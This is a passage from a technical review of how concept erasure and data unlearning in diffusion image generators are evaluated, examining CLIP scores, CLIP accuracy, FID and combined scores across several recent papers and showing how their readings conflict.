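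The percentages and the CLIP averages are not perfectly comparable, because the percentages cover only the ten objects, whereas the CLIP averages apparently include the three styles as well. Lu and colleagues also describe the classifier in two ways, as an ImageNet classifier and as one trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. A classifier with only ten classes would have put even unrelated pictures in the erased class about one time in ten on average, so the shares near zero suggest that the one they used had many more classes, probably all 1,000 in ImageNet.

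That would help explain the result for gradient ascent. One of the erased objects was the English springer spaniel. If the edited generator draws another breed of dog instead, a 1,000-class classifier counts the spaniel as gone, but the picture still fits the words "English springer spaniel" much better than a picture of a bridge would. UCE's scores also have about twice the standard deviation of gradient ascent's (5.2 against 2.7). This would fit a mixture of pictures that still clearly show the concept and others unrelated to it.

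### A scale that runs from about 20 to 32

In practice, the cosine stays well above zero even when a picture and a text have nothing in common, although it can in principle fall to zero or below. STEREO's pictures average 19.6, although the classifier recognised none of them. *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints* (Panda, M S and colleagues, 2025) reports cosines between 0.21 and 0.26 for erased styles and objects, computed with the same version of CLIP.

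The top of the range is low too. With this version of CLIP, *Moonworks Lunara Aesthetic Dataset* (2026) reports an average cosine between its pictures and their own captions of 0.317, with a standard deviation of 0.025. *Modest-Align* (2025) finds that scores cluster around 30 in four widely used datasets of captioned pictures. *CLIP Score*, part of the documentation for the evaluation program eval-learn, gives 20 to 35 as typical for Stable Diffusion models.

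Both limits follow from CLIP's training, which depended only on the gap between the right text's cosine and those of the wrong texts. It compares the exponentials of the scaled cosines, so at the maximum scaling of 100, a text with a cosine of 0.30 gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of a text with a cosine of 0.25. If both cosines rise by 0.2, the ratio stays the same. Training therefore does not directly push the cosines of unrelated pairs down to zero or those of matching pairs up to one.

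CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of their shared space, as a plot in *Learning Shared Representations from Unpaired Data* (2025) shows for captioned photographs. Researchers call this the modality gap, and *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) measures it as the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. Each vector can be thought of as a part common to all images, or to all texts, plus a part specific to that image or text. For an unrelated image and text, the cosine depends mostly on the common parts.

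Lu and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the usable range of CLIP scores. The original model averages 30.2 on the 13 concepts, and the generators with no recognisable trace of them average 19.6, a range of about 10.6 points. The best and worst methods differ by 2.4 points on unrelated concepts, which is 23 per cent of that range. The corresponding gap in recognised pictures is 22.8 percentage points, or 29 per cent of the original model's 78. On this scale the two measures of damage nearly agree. The CLIP scores look reassuring mainly because readers expect a scale from 0 to 100.

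*Learning Shared Representations from Unpaired Data* calls the CLIP score hard to interpret and proposes dividing it by the score of the correct pair, which should give values between about 0 and 1. But unrelated pairs also score above zero, and division does not remove that floor. STEREO's 19.6 divided by the original model's 30.2 is still 0.65. To remove the floor, one would have to subtract the score of an unrelated pair before dividing.

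A research group using a fixed threshold would need to find it for its own version of CLIP and its own prompts. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) compared CLIP scores with how well people picked the right one of four descriptions, and supports a threshold for a good match at a cosine between 0.24 and 0.26. Gradient ascent's average of 24.3 (a cosine of 0.243) would fall just inside that band. But both *Moonworks Lunara Aesthetic Dataset* and eval-learn's documentation warn against comparing absolute values between versions of CLIP.

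### The rest of the prompt and the rest of the picture

Prompts usually contain more than the erased concept. One of Panda and colleagues' prompts asks for a barn on a quiet farm in the style of Van Gogh. The CLIP cosine similarity between the prompt and the picture is 0.358 before unlearning and 0.259 afterwards. For another prompt, which asks for a car going downhill, the original model's picture shows the right car but scores 0.273, only 0.014 more than the barn that is supposed to have lost its style.

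Panda and colleagues treat the falls in CLIP similarity as successful suppression, and their sample pictures support this reading. The falls alone would not be enough evidence, because the score for the full prompt drops whether the picture loses the brushwork or keeps it and loses the barn. Scoring the picture separately against "a barn on a quiet farm" and "in the style of Van Gogh" would help to distinguish the two cases.

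Some words also affect CLIPScore more than others. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (2024) shows captions that score highly because a conspicuous term such as "zebra" or "superman" fits the picture, even though another word is wrong, such as "cookie" where the picture shows a child. The score may therefore hardly change when the erased concept is a minor detail of the prompt. Erasing the most conspicuous concept will change the score a lot, but damage to everything else will be harder to detect.

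*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* reports that when CLIP matches images with texts, it largely ignores which words belong together. A generator that could no longer put the right colour on the right object could therefore lose few points on CLIP similarity, even if it drew a blue car beside a red house when the prompt asked for a red car beside a blue house. Lu and colleagues' prompts name a single object or style, so this weakness can't explain much of their table, but it matters more for retain sets made of full captions.

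Extra detail in a picture can lower the score too. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) finds that CLIP tends to give higher scores to plain pictures that show just what the text mentions than to richer pictures that people like better. It models the score as

CLIP score ≈ I(v;t) / √( I(t) · I(v) )

where I(t) is the information in the text, I(v) the information in the picture, and I(v;t) the information they share. Suppose the text holds 1 unit and the picture shows all of it. If the picture holds 4 units in total, the score is 1/√4 = 0.5. If it holds 9 units, the score is 0.33, although it matches the text just as well. The formula is only a rough model, and it wrongly predicts a score of zero for unrelated pairs. But it makes clear why unlearning could raise a retain score by making the pictures plainer.

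Something like this may have happened in Lu and colleagues' test. Four of the seven methods have a higher CLIP text score on unrelated concepts than the original model's 30.2, although the classifier recognises fewer of their pictures. The differences are at most one point and the two tests used different pictures, so chance could explain the result equally well.

### CLIP accuracy

A more promising remedy is to use CLIP as a classifier. CLIP accuracy compares each picture with two or more texts and counts how often the text for the concept has the highest cosine similarity to the picture. Any baseline similarity common to all the texts then cancels out.

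Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, report both scores for SDXL, a larger successor to the first Stable Diffusion models. Their own method, SPACE, extends UCE by setting most of the cross-attention weights to zero. These are some of their results for erasing Van Gogh's style, with Picasso as one of the styles to keep:

| Method | Van Gogh: CLIP score ↓ | Van Gogh: CLIP accuracy ↓ | Picasso: CLIP score ↑ | Picasso: CLIP accuracy ↑ |
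|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.81 | 100% | 34.06 | 100% |
| UCE | 33.56 | 86% | 33.68 | 98% |
| SPEED | 33.49 | 92% | 33.67 | 100% |
| SPACE | 30.00 | 72% | 27.85 | 58% |

UCE lowers the CLIP score for Van Gogh by only 0.25, but it lowers CLIP accuracy by 14 points. SPEED, another method that computes new weights from a formula, lowers the score slightly more but the accuracy less. All the accuracies are even numbers, which suggests 50 pictures per style, so UCE's 14-point drop would be seven pictures.

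CLIP accuracy also makes side effects easier to notice. When used to erase Van Gogh's style, SPACE left its accuracy at 72 per cent but reduced Picasso's to 58, so by this measure it harmed a style it should have kept more than the one it was meant to erase. Novello and Tonello nevertheless credit SPACE with the best trade-off between erasure and preservation. Picasso's accuracy stayed at 92 per cent when SPACE erased Monet along with Van Gogh, so the harm was not consistent.

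The weak point of CLIP accuracy is the choice of alternative texts. Xiahou, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Acupuncturist*, compare each picture with the concept's name and with an empty text, and count the concept as present if the name has the higher cosine similarity. A picture can match the name better than an empty text without showing the concept. Suppose a picture of a barn has a cosine similarity of 0.24 with "church", 0.20 with the empty text and 0.29 with "barn". It counts as a church when the only alternative is the empty text, but not when "barn" is also an option.

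Xiahou and colleagues also ran a separate classifier built for each type of concept, which allows a direct check. They used SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of SDXL that makes a picture in one to four steps. Two of the methods they tested are ConceptPrune, which switches off neurons linked to the concept, and SAEUron, which suppresses internal features while the generator runs. The table shows how many pictures still contained the concept according to each measure:

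| Generator | Concept | Concept classifier | CLIP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one step | Van Gogh | 42% | 89% |
| UCE, one step | Van Gogh | 10% | 61% |
| ESD, four steps | Parachute | 17% | 68% |
| ConceptPrune, four steps | Church | 78% | 57% |
| SAEUron, four steps | Church | 80% | 50% |

The disagreement goes in both directions, so a stricter threshold would not settle it. In the first row, the classifier misses the style in most of the pictures before anything has been erased, which casts doubt on the classifier, the one-step pictures or both. Xiahou and colleagues looked at ESD's pictures for the parachute prompt and found them dense, abstract and cartoonish. The classifier may have missed parachutes because the pictures were distorted. They add that pictures with similar classifier results can differ in how much of the concept a person still recognises.

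Other papers give CLIP a longer list of texts. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses CLIP to classify pictures of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses 200 candidates, half of them erased and half retained. A longer list makes the retention test harder to pass but the erasure test easier, because CLIP may match a slightly altered Snoopy to another cartoon dog on the list. CLIP accuracies are therefore not comparable between papers that use different lists, but within one table they are easier to interpret than an average cosine.

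For *SPEED* (2025), 30 people recruited online judged the pictures directly, voting on whether Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob had visibly gone. They rated SPEED about as successful as RECE. The paper argues that stronger edits, which turn Snoopy into something unrecognisable or Mickey into an ordinary human figure, risk damaging what the generator should keep. If so, lowering the CLIP score further achieves little once people no longer recognise the character.

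### Avoiding a concept or destroying knowledge of it

Even perfect agreement between CLIP, classifiers and people would only show what the generator produces when given the concept's name. Lu and colleagues point out that a diffusion model also produces a coherent picture when the prompt is a random string of letters. We would therefore expect a coherent picture of something else both from a generator that can no longer produce the concept and from one that still can, but not when prompted with its name.

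"When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?" distinguishes two ways in which erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit interferes with the prompt's influence but leaves the model's knowledge of the concept in place. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the model less likely to generate the concept, with or without a prompt.

The difference is easiest to see in how Stable Diffusion uses a prompt. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the unfinished picture twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one. The generator then exaggerates the difference:

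noise to remove = N(empty) + s · [ N(prompt) − N(empty) ]

Here N is the network's prediction and s is a number that users often set to 7.5. If an edit makes the network treat "garbage truck" like an empty prompt, the bracket becomes zero and the generator draws what it would have drawn with no prompt. N(empty) may not have changed, and it can still contain everything the network learned about garbage trucks. Lu and colleagues ran UCE with an empty text as the replacement, which targets this outcome. Destruction would have to change N(empty) as well. The prompt would then still pull the picture towards a garbage truck, but the nearest thing the generator could draw might be a bus.

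A second possible explanation for gradient ascent's high CLIP text score is the kind of picture that replaces the erased concept. Lu and colleagues tracked the pictures as erasure became stronger. They found that gradient ascent and Task Vector often settled on one consistent replacement close to the original concept, while the two versions of ESD produced varied pictures. A close replacement keeps the CLIP text score higher than a random picture does. If this explains the scores, treating the lowest score as best favours methods that avoid a concept over methods that destroy it. STEREO does not fit this pattern, because it resembles a destruction method in several tests but has the lowest score of all. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent replacement.

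In a separate test, inputs found through a targeted search brought back many of the erased concepts, most often in generators edited with UCE and ESD-x. Lu and colleagues conclude from all their tests that most current methods rely on avoidance. Gradient ascent comes closest to destruction but badly damages unrelated concepts, while Task Vector and STEREO look like avoidance in some tests and destruction in others. The distinction matters for anyone who releases a model's weights, because other people can then train the model further. According to *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), researchers still rarely examine whether erasure survives such training.

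### The masked-image test

In one test, Lu and colleagues took pictures of each concept, covered a square in the middle and had the edited generators fill it in. They reasoned that a generator that retained nothing of the concept should not be able to fill the gap correctly.

| Method | CLIP text score inside the square ↓ | Whole picture recognised ↓ |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 29.5 | 77.7% |
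| UCE | 26.9 | 69.1% |
| ESD-x | 26.8 | 69.1% |
| ESD-u | 23.9 | 68.5% |
| RECE | 26.3 | 68.2% |
| Task Vector | 25.9 | 66.8% |
| STEREO | 22.7 | 63.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.8 | 61.7% |

After erasure, the classifier still recognised the concept in 62 to 69 per cent of the completed pictures, against 78 per cent for the original model. These scores do not prove that all seven methods left most of the knowledge intact, because the visible part of a picture may be enough to identify it, as with the smaller holes in Li and colleagues' experiments. The square measured 225 by 225 pixels in a picture of 512 by 512, or only 19 per cent of the area, and the classifier received the whole picture.

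Lu and colleagues computed the CLIP score only inside the square, so that the visible part of the picture would not inflate it. They did not do the same for the classifier, and they do not report how often it recognises a picture whose square is left blank. That figure would have shown how much of the 62 to 69 per cent comes from the visible part alone.

Gradient ascent and STEREO provide a rough substitute. Lu and colleagues report that both filled in little or nothing meaningful, yet the classifier recognised 62 and 64 per cent of their pictures. The visible part therefore seems to account for most of the recognition, with a good filling adding only about 15 points. UCE and ESD-x, at 69 per cent, recover somewhat less than half of that. Each figure has a margin of about two points, so this is modest evidence that UCE and ESD-x kept some knowledge of the concepts, far weaker than the raw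 percentages suggest.

The scores inside the square are more informative, but the floor affects them too. Task Vector filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, but its average is 25.9, only 1.1 points above gradient ascent's. The painting is also hard to interpret as an example, because a generator might continue the swirls from the visible sky without having learned anything about Van Gogh. Only a retain-only model given the same picture could show how much of the painting can be filled in this way.

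Lu and colleagues' test with partly finished pictures separates the methods much better. The original model carried out the first 5 of 50 denoising steps, and the edited generator did the rest. The classifier then recognised the erased concept in 43 per cent of UCE's pictures, compared with 4.4 per cent when UCE's generator started from scratch. For gradient ascent the figure was 1.1 per cent. When the original model did the first ten steps, the figures rose to 62 per cent for UCE and 3.2 per cent for gradient ascent. STEREO went from 3 to 21 per cent, so how thorough it appears depends on how many steps the original model does first. Gradient ascent is hard to compare fairly with the other methods, however, because its generators also fail to draw about half of the unrelated objects recognisably.

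Some recent work examines the network's internal activity instead of its pictures. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) and Xiahou and colleagues both use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break this activity down into many separate features. Xiahou and colleagues list the 20 most active features before and after unlearning and calculate what share of them stays the same, r₁ for prompts with the erased concept and r₂ for other prompts. Their score is

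( (1 − r₁) + r₂ ) / 2

and higher is better. A generator that nobody has edited scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, but so does one in which every feature has changed, with (1 + 0)/2. UCE scores 0.57 and ConceptPrune 0.58, and Xiahou and colleagues attribute the first to a weak edit and the second to damage among unrelated features. The combined score can't distinguish these two faults, so r₁ and r₂ would be more useful as separate columns.

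## When papers read the same score in opposite directions

Papers on concept erasure disagree about which way some scores should move. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery*, count a low CLIP text score on the erased concept as success. George, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *TILDE*, want a high score on prompts that name the concept, as long as the concept itself is gone, so the same generator can rank first under one rule and last under the other.

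The two papers edit nearly identical versions of Stable Diffusion. Zhou and colleagues' method, EUPMU, limits how much each training step may harm the retain set. TILDE makes pictures of the erased concept less likely and is designed to leave the relative probabilities of all other pictures unchanged.

Three more papers from the same period add rules. *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) introduces LACU, which erases concepts one after another. *Forget Many, Forget Right* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces ScaPre, which erases dozens of concepts at once. *Unlearn in Context* (Pham, Truong and colleagues, 2026) improves existing methods by training them on more varied prompts.

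| Score | Paper | Pictures scored | Compared with | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text score | Zhou and colleagues | Erased concept | Its name, or a prompt containing it | Low |
| CLIP text score | Deng and colleagues | Erased artists' styles | Text naming the style | Low |
| CLIP text score | George and colleagues, for both TILDE and LACU | Prompts naming the erased concept | The whole prompt | High |
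| CLIP text score | All five papers | Kept concepts or ordinary captions | The prompt or caption | High |
| CLIP image similarity | Pham and colleagues | Erased concept | Presumably the original model's picture | Low |
| CLIP image similarity | Pham and colleagues | Kept concepts | Presumably the original model's picture | High |
| FID | Zhou and colleagues | Erased concept | The original model's pictures | High |
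| FID | Zhou and colleagues | Kept concepts | The original model's pictures | Low |
| FID | George and colleagues, for TILDE | Retain prompts | The original model's pictures | Low |
| FID | Deng and colleagues; Pham and colleagues | COCO captions | COCO photographs | Low |

Papers define "unlearning accuracy" in opposite ways. George and colleagues measure the share of pictures without the concept, so 100 per cent is perfect, while Deng and colleagues measure the share in which a classifier still finds the concept, so zero is perfect. Zhou and colleagues use the term both ways in one paper, where the best value is 0 when they remove classes from Stable Diffusion and 100 when they remove a class from an image classifier.

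### A dog in Van Gogh's style

Suppose a user asks an unlearned generator for a dog in Van Gogh's style. The CLIP text scores in this table are invented but within CLIP's usual range.

| Picture | CLIP text score for the whole prompt | Style gone? | Dog drawn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog in Van Gogh's brushwork | 33 | No | Yes |
| An ordinary photograph of a dog | 26 | Yes | Yes |
| A Van Gogh landscape with no dog | 26 | No | No |
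| A photograph of a bridge | 18 | Yes | No |
| Grey static | 16 | Yes | No |

If a lower score is better, static ranks first and the bridge second. This rule suits someone who mainly wants assurance that the style is gone, since a picture that matches nothing in the prompt is unlikely to be in Van Gogh's style, but it also penalises the generator for drawing the dog.

If a higher CLIP text score is better, the untouched Van Gogh dog ranks first, which would make no sense as a measure of forgetting. George and colleagues therefore read the score together with unlearn accuracy, which rules out the two pictures that still have the style. Among the other three, the photograph of the dog scores highest. With unlearn accuracy measuring forgetting, the CLIP text score can then measure whether the generator followed the rest of the prompt.

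Whether a low CLIP score is a sensible goal depends on the text compared with the picture. For cartoon characters, Zhou and colleagues use only the name, such as "Snoopy", so a low score makes sense. For painters, their example text is a whole prompt, "A quiet moment in Rembrandt's interior scene". A generator that drops Rembrandt's style but still draws a quiet interior gets a higher, and therefore worse, score than one that draws neither.

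After EUPMU erases Rembrandt's style, the CLIP score for Rembrandt prompts falls from 71.7 to 27.6. These values appear to be cosines multiplied by 250, which would mean a fall from 0.29 to 0.11. Lu and colleagues' generators with no recognisable trace of the erased concept still averaged about 0.20. Versions of CLIP differ, but 0.11 is low enough to suggest that the generator no longer produces ordinary pictures for these prompts. Any such damage seems confined to Rembrandt, because the score for Van Gogh prompts hardly changes, from 73.2 to 73.0.

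George and colleagues report results for several methods of erasing Van Gogh's style, so readers can apply both rules to the same generators. The last two columns give the share of pictures in which a vision-language model found the concept requested in the prompt.

| Method | Unlearn accuracy | CLIP text score on forget prompts | Related concepts drawn | Unrelated concepts drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
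| UCE | 49% | 32.5 | 91% | 89% |
| Concept Ablation | 95% | 27.6 | 81% | 85% |
| TILDE | 95% | 27.1 | 75% | 86% |
| Meta-unlearning | 43% | 20.2 | 43% | 49% |
| MACE | 100% | 17.9 | 0% | 0% |

If a low CLIP text score is better, MACE ranks first, although its generator can no longer draw anything it was tested on. Meta-unlearning, which is designed to stop a generator from relearning a concept, ranks second, although the judge still found Van Gogh's style in 57 per cent of its pictures. If a high score is better and unlearn accuracy also counts, the remaining candidates are TILDE and Concept Ablation, which trains the generator to treat the concept as a more general one. On Van Gogh's style, Concept Ablation has a slightly higher CLIP text score than TILDE and does clearly better on related concepts.

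MACE may have collapsed because of how George and colleagues ran it. When Deng and colleagues used MACE to erase 50 artists at once, the model's CLIP text score on ordinary captions fell from 31.4 to 30.1.

Another entry in George and colleagues' results looks like a failed run. For Pikachu, ESD-x has an unlearn accuracy of 100 per cent, zero retention and a CLIP text score of 0.0 on all three sets of prompts. If a lower CLIP score is better, no method could beat this result. The published averages for characters can be reproduced only by including this run.

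TILDE's training also uses the rule that low is better, but with a limit. It computes s, the average cosine between a picture and one or more short descriptions of the concept, such as "Van Gogh style", and gives the picture a penalty of

0 if s ≤ τ, and λ · (e^(10(s − τ)) − 1) if s > τ

where λ sets the strength and the threshold τ is 0.20 for styles. The aim is to multiply the picture's original probability by e^(−penalty) and then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. With τ at 0.20, a picture with s = 0.30 has a penalty of about 1.72λ, while every picture at or below 0.20 has none.

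George and colleagues tried erasing Pikachu without the threshold, so every picture received a penalty. Unlearn accuracy reached 100 per cent, but the generator drew related concepts correctly only 8 per cent of the time and unrelated ones 49 per cent of the time. Using a threshold of 0.22 erased Pikachu almost as completely and raised those figures to 76 and 88 per cent. Lowering CLIP similarity to the concept's name therefore helps only up to a point, but a downward arrow in a results table marks lower scores as better without showing that limit.

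The same conflict affects CLIP image similarity. Pham and colleagues pair prompts such as "Henry Cavill waving" with versions that replace the name with a neutral term, so that the edit removes the person and keeps the waving. A successful edit should leave much of the picture unchanged, but their erasure score penalizes any remaining similarity.

The results for Mario show how the similarity score can be misleading. The improved version of AGE, a method that picks a suitable replacement for each concept, scores lower than ACE, another erasure method (60.3 against 64.5), which would suggest that AGE removed more of Mario. But on a scale of 0 to 100, a vision-language model rated Mario's presence at 6.0 in AGE's pictures and 0.3 in ACE's. ACE's similarity may be higher because it kept more of the scene around the missing character.

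### What FID is measured from

Deng et al. and Pham et al. compute retain FID against COCO photographs, whereas Zhou et al. and George et al. compute it against the original model's images. Lower is better in all four cases, but a low score means the unlearned model's images resemble real photographs in the first two and the original model's output in the last two.

When FID is measured against photographs, a low value means that the pictures resemble photographs about as well as they did before unlearning. The original model already scores above zero, with 13.60 in Deng and colleagues' test and 14.04 in Pham and colleagues'. An unlearned generator can score slightly better than the original, as the improved version of AGE does with 13.82.

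Two generators can also be equally far from the photographs but far from each other. After erasing 50 artists, ScaPre has an FID of 14.37, only 0.77 above the original model. FID is a squared distance, so ScaPre is about 3.79 from the photographs and the original model about 3.69. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two models is between 0.10 (the difference) and 7.48 (the sum), so the FID between them could be anywhere from 0.01 to 56. Their similar scores against photographs therefore don't show whether unlearning changed the generator's ordinary pictures slightly or a great deal.

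Computing FID against the original model's pictures directly measures how much the generator has changed. A low value then means that the generator behaves much as it did before, flaws included. An unchanged generator scores exactly zero if it starts from the same random numbers, and somewhat above zero with new ones because the samples are finite. Zhou and colleagues report an FID of 23 for Picasso after EUPMU erases Van Gogh, but they leave the original model's FID blank, so readers cannot tell how much of the 23 comes from unlearning.

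This reference also favours methods that do very little. In George and colleagues' table for TILDE, the EDiff method has the lowest average FID for styles, at 6.8, but an unlearn accuracy of 32 per cent. TILDE has an FID of 9.6 and an unlearn accuracy of 88 per cent. EDiff's lower FID would be an advantage only if EDiff had forgotten as much as TILDE.

Zhou and colleagues want a large distance between the unlearned model's pictures of the erased concept and the original model's. Some distance is necessary because a plain dog has different features from a Van Gogh dog. In their test on Van Gogh prompts, the distance is 229 for EUPMU and 179 for ESD. Judging which is closer to the right distance requires a retain-only model, which Varshney and Torra used as their reference.

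### Related and unrelated concepts

A single retention score can hide damage to the concepts closest to the erased one. George and colleagues explain in the LACU paper that neighbouring concepts share internal representations, so an edit aimed at one also disturbs the others. They therefore test related concepts, such as Impressionism after erasing Van Gogh, separately from unrelated ones.

They erased ten concepts in sequence from Stable Diffusion 1.5, including Pikachu, Lionel Messi, apples and Van Gogh's style, and averaged the results over five random orders. The original model drew the requested concept in 89 per cent of its pictures. The table gives the corresponding shares for related and unrelated concepts after one, five and ten erasures:

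| Method | Related: 1 → 5 → 10 | Unrelated: 1 → 5 → 10 |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 65% → 30% → 8% | 39% → 26% → 5% |
| AGE | 49% → 36% → 15% | 82% → 55% → 23% |
| Concept Ablation | 73% → 58% → 34% | 84% → 64% → 34% |
| DUGE | 70% → 73% → 62% | 85% → 80% → 73% |
| LACU | 84% → 80% → 72% | 89% → 87% → 87% |

After one erasure, AGE loses 7 percentage points on unrelated concepts and 40 on related ones, so testing only unrelated concepts would miss the larger loss. Between the first and tenth erasures, LACU's score falls by 2 points on unrelated concepts and 12 on related ones. UCE, by contrast, does more damage to unrelated concepts throughout, so testing only related concepts could also understate the damage.

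To find neighbours, LACU compares how the diffusion model itself reacts to two prompts, a and b:

distance = average of ‖N(x, a) − N(x, b)‖²

where x is a noisy picture and N is the noise that the network predicts in it when given the prompt. If the two predictions are nearly the same, the generator treats the prompts alike. LACU picks the ten closest concepts from a list that a language model has suggested, and trains the edited generator to keep drawing them as before.

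In a single experiment with ten erasures, this extra training raised the score for related concepts from 39 to 74 per cent and for unrelated ones from 78 to 87. The much larger gain for related concepts supports George and colleagues' explanation. The test prompts were new, but the related concepts may overlap with those that LACU's training protected. If so, its advantage over other methods partly reflects the choice of test.

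Deng and colleagues test close neighbours more severely, with five groups of similar-looking ImageNet classes. In each group, they erase two classes and try to keep the other three. Here are some of their results:

| Method | Erased classes still recognised | Similar classes still recognised | CLIP text score on COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.9% | 86.6% | 31.4 |
| MACE | 76.4% | 78.6% | 31.0 |
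| ESD | 55.6% | 57.7% | 29.8 |
| UCE | 2.9% | 5.6% | 28.0 |
| ScaPre | 5.8% | 76.3% | 30.2 |

For each of the seven rival methods in the full table, the two shares differ by less than 3 points, about the same gap as in the original model. By this measure, none of them could erase a breed of dog without losing similar breeds to the same extent. ScaPre's gap is 70.5 points. Deng and colleagues designed both the test and the winning method, so another group should repeat the test. ESD and ScaPre are only 0.4 points apart in CLIP text score on general captions, so that score barely reflects the difference between them.

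### Combining forgetting and quality into one number

Deng and colleagues also combine forgetting and quality into a score called UQ, short for Unlearn & Quality. Let A be the percentage of pictures in which a classifier still recognises the erased concept, and C the CLIP text score on COCO captions. For each measure they take the mean μ and standard deviation σ over all the methods in the table, and then compute

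a = 1 / (1 + e^(−(μ_A − A)/σ_A))

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C − μ_C)/σ_C))

UQ = 100 × 2ac / (a + c)

The last step takes the harmonic mean of a and c, which is low unless both are reasonably high. An average method gets a = 0.5 and c = 0.5, so its UQ is 50. Because μ and σ come from the other methods, a method's UQ depends on which others are in the table.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A strong eraser leaves the concept recognisable in 10 per cent of pictures and has a CLIP text score of 29. A gentle eraser leaves it in 50 per cent and scores 31. With only these two in the table, each is one standard deviation better than average on one measure and one worse on the other. The two parts are then 0.73 and 0.27 for both methods, and both get a UQ of 39. A third method breaks the tie:

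| Methods in the table | UQ of the strong eraser | UQ of the gentle eraser |
|---|---|---|
| These two only | 39 | 39 |
| Plus one that barely forgets (90% recognised, CLIP 31) | 31 | 57 |
| Plus one that damages quality (10% recognised, CLIP 27) | 57 | 31 |

The same two generators appear in all three rows. In each row, the third method does not beat the winner on either measure, but adding it determines which of the two generators wins.

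This also happens with Deng and colleagues' published numbers for ten ImageNet classes. Their UQ values can be reproduced only by counting the original model as one of the methods. Forget-Me-Not then scores 37.4 and UCE 37.2, although the erased classes remain recognisable in 72 per cent of Forget-Me-Not's pictures and only 8.5 per cent of UCE's. Without the original model, UCE scores 38.6 and Forget-Me-Not 31.6, while ScaPre ranks first in both cases.

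UQ values from different tables are not comparable either. When Deng and colleagues went from 10 erased classes to a set of 50, ScaPre left more of the erased material recognisable (3.9 per cent, up from 0.8), and its CLIP text score fell from 30.4 to 29.4. But its UQ rose from 64.1 to 65.3 because some of its rivals got much worse.

For the similar-looking classes they also use a simpler score, the harmonic mean of the percentage forgotten and the percentage preserved. UCE forgets 97.1 per cent and preserves 5.6, so it scores 2 × 97.1 × 5.6 / (97.1 + 5.6), or 10.6. Adding another method to the comparison cannot change UCE's score. The harmonic mean still gives forgetting and preservation equal weight, which may not suit someone removing a private face, so the two percentages should appear next to it.

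### Shared benchmarks and new prompts

Shared benchmarks fix at least some of these choices in advance. Sarwar and colleagues list several for image generators:

| Benchmark | Material | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| UnlearnCanvas | 60 painting styles and 20 kinds of object | Forgetting of styles, retention, and the quality and variety of the pictures |
| Holistic Unlearning Benchmark | 33 concepts, with about 16,000 prompts for each | Faithfulness, match with the prompt, robustness and efficiency |
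| Six-CD | Six categories of concept, with prompts in two versions | Removal of concepts, and whether the generator keeps the rest |

UnlearnCanvas combines styles with objects, so a test can check whether an object, such as a dog, still appears after the model unlearns the style. George and colleagues follow Six-CD in treating a higher CLIP text score as better. Six-CD calls this kind of retention "in-prompt retainability". Its paired prompts, one with the unwanted concept and one without, also make it easy to score the rest of the prompt separately, and a high score on that part is good under either rule.

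A benchmark can still include an unsuitable classifier. George and colleagues followed UnlearnCanvas's procedure for FID but rejected its style classifier. The benchmark's "Van Gogh" pictures differ from the painter's actual work in colour, brushwork and composition, and the researchers found that the classifier generalised poorly to pictures closer to the real paintings. A generator could therefore keep Van Gogh's actual style and still appear to have forgotten it.

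With a fixed list of prompts, researchers can also adjust a method, deliberately or not, until it does well on the published wording. Instead of using a fixed list, they can write new test prompts for each concept and keep them out of training. For TILDE, George and colleagues had a language model write 30 training prompts per concept, then tested the generator on 20 different prompts, with eight pictures for each. A generator that had only learned to avoid the training sentences would probably fail this test.

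A small set of new prompts makes scores less precise and harder to compare across papers. With 160 pictures and an unlearn accuracy of 95 per cent, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points if the pictures are independent. It approaches 5 points if all eight pictures from a prompt tend to succeed or fail together, and a difference of a few points between two methods then means little. With 16,000 independent prompts, the standard error would be below 0.2 points. New prompts can also be easier or harder than those in an earlier paper, so every method in a comparison, as well as the original model, has to run on the same new set.

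## Forgetting particular training images

Someone who wants a private photograph deleted usually only needs the generator to stop reproducing that photograph. If it shows a woman in a red coat, the generator can still draw other women in red coats. In *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Alberti and colleagues (2025) call this data unlearning, as opposed to concept erasure. They designed most of the tests that later papers use.

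*ReTrack* adopts these tests and scores quality and forgetting separately. It uses FID, the Inception Score and CLIP-IQA only to measure picture quality, and never counts a worse score on them as better. CLIP-IQA uses CLIP to judge whether a picture looks more like a good photograph than a bad one, without reference to the prompt. The forgetting scores are how often the deleted image appears, the likelihood the model assigns to it, and its similarity to the model's outputs.

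### Redirecting a photograph to its neighbours

There are four tests:

- MNIST T-Shirt adds T-shirt pictures to 60,000 handwritten digits, at a rate of about 1 per cent. The generator has to stop drawing T-shirts.
- CelebA-HQ contains 30,000 celebrity portraits. ReTrack removes ten of them, each from a fresh copy of the original model.
- CIFAR-10 works the same way, again with ten images.
- Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces some of its training photographs almost exactly when it receives their captions. The test covers 48 of them.

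For Stable Diffusion, Alberti and colleagues built both the retain and forget sets from the model's own output. They generated 128 images for each prompt and sorted them by similarity to the training photograph. The copies form the forget set, and the rest form the retain set.

ReTrack takes a forget image a and adds noise n to it:

x = γ·a + σ·n

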